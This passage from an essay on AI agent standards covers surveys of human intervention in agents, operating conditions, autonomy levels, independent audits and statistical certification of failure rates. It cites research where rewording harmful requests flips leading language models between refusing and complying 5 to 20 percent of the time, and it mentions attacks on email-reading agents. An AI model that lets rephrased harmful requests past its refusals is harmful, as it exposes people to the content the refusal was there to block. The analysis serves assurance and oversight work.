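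Many organisations are far more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents. It found that 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The builders' main difficulty was making agents reliable.

This restraint was probably reasonable for many tasks at the time. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes ten steps without error 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it would complete a hundred steps 90 percent of the time. A limit that suited the models of 2025 may therefore be much too strict for better ones, especially where someone can easily undo a mistake.

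The survey did not compare restricted agents with freer ones on the same work, so it cannot show how often the limits were mistaken. It also covered only people who already worked with agents, so it provides little evidence about organisations that refused them altogether. A company could test its own limit by letting an agent run past it on a copy of the company's data and counting the errors.

### Saying where an agent may work

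In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed borrowing the idea of operating conditions from self-driving cars. An engineer can assess the safety of a general-purpose model only as part of a system with a defined use. For the invoice agent, the conditions might be "invoices in English or French under 5,000 euros, from suppliers already on file, with no access to email". The harness can enforce most of these limits, whereas drivers were responsible for following the limits in Autopilot's manual.

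It is hard to decide who should write an agent's operating conditions. A model's developer cannot foresee every use, and the company that builds an agent on the model may not know how the developer tested it. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list the components a system depends on or who is responsible where those components connect. The company that deploys the agent is best placed to write the conditions, provided that the developer supplies test results for a comparable setup.

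Levels of autonomy could add a description of the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent needs consent, while an observer watches and can stop it. The paper treats the level as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent may have a low level. But an approver who consents to everything is in practice an observer, and these levels, like SAE's levels for cars, do not include how often the agent fails.

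A buyer also has to find the information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public facts about 30 agents in a common format, much as NIST's compendium does for robots. For 25 of the 30, the index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found none from outside testers. Developers may have tested more than they published. An index can show buyers which results are missing, as NIST's "abstained" mark does, but it can't provide those results.

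Official work on agent standards is at an early stage. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. An agreed way to identify an agent would help a bank check whom the agent is acting for and what it is allowed to do, but would not establish how reliably it performs those tasks.

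The EU has binding rules for AI but few agreed ways to measure performance. Its AI Act requires systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, to be accurate and robust, but does not specify an acceptable failure rate. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice lists capabilities to assess, including autonomy and tool use. Those duties fall on the model's developer, while much of an agent's risk comes from permissions that someone else grants.

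### How much an audit can establish

Outsiders have to take much of a developer's safety evidence on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material and rate how much confidence their findings deserve on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

At level 1, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they get more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

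The numbers are easy to misread in the same way as SAE's levels. A higher level means that the audit is more reliable, not that the company is safer, and an audit at level 2 could produce a damning report. The scale also doesn't specify what auditors should measure the company against, so it needs accompanying performance standards.

Agents change quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. An audit of the invoice agent would expire once someone gave the agent access to email. They also want safeguards to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. The paper's proposal to disclose auditors' financial ties would help readers judge such interests.

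### A failure rate set in public

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes separating the choice of an acceptable risk from the test of whether a system meets it. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A tester would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system would receive a certificate if that bound was no higher than the authority's limit. An update to the system would require a new test.

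The testing method needs no access to the model's internals. The tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, the tester records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these figures follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often the model would give a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for chance.

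That margin makes very low limits impractical. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln 100 / (2n)) for n photographs at 99 percent confidence. A margin of 1 percent takes about 23,000 photographs. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Even if that limit applied to each photograph instead of each hour, a margin of one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion photographs.

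The bell-curve assumption is another weakness, because it often fails for language models when the tester adds typing errors to a sentence. In one such check the method still came close, estimating 94.44 percent when the true value was 94.61 percent, but that gap of 0.17 percentage points is about 1.7 million times one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept, and they exclude deliberate attacks, which are a serious danger for any agent that reads email.

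Their first step is more useful for agents than their statistics. If an authority allowed one wrong payment in 10,000, a tester could run the invoice agent on about 30,000 realistic test invoices. If the agent made no wrong payments, the usual zero-failure bound would show with 95 percent confidence that it met the limit. Unlike a robotaxi company, the tester can run many copies at once. Long tasks would cost far more to test, since GPT-6 Astra's best run through ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000.

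The range of test inputs matters as much as their number. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A certifier who tests only one wording of each request could therefore approve an unsafe agent.

### Would standards freeze poor measures?

ARC-AGI-3 gives critics of early standards a good argument. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed it with the adapter. ARC Prize is already preparing a successor for early 2027. If a regulator had written a pass mark for ARC-AGI-3 into law, the required test would no longer separate the best models. Developers would also have had a reason to train for that test and neglect whatever it left out. The coverage study supports the same argument, since a law based on the popular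 benchmarks of 2025 would have rewarded exam knowledge and largely left out autonomy.

This objection is strong against fixed benchmarks and pass marks but much weaker against reporting standards. A rule requiring every published score to list the model version, harness, tools, permissions, level of effort and number of runs would have been as useful in March as in December. NIST's stair test has remained usable through several generations of robots because it does not prescribe how a robot climbs. Limits on harm also go out of date slowly. "No more than one wrong payment in 10,000" would remain meaningful whichever model processed the invoices, though the authority might tighten it as agents improved.

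Reporting rules also have drawbacks. Developers may consider parts of a harness secret, and small companies would have more paperwork. But if standards are delayed, each developer picks its own threshold, baseline and test setup, and OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows how much those choices can change a score.
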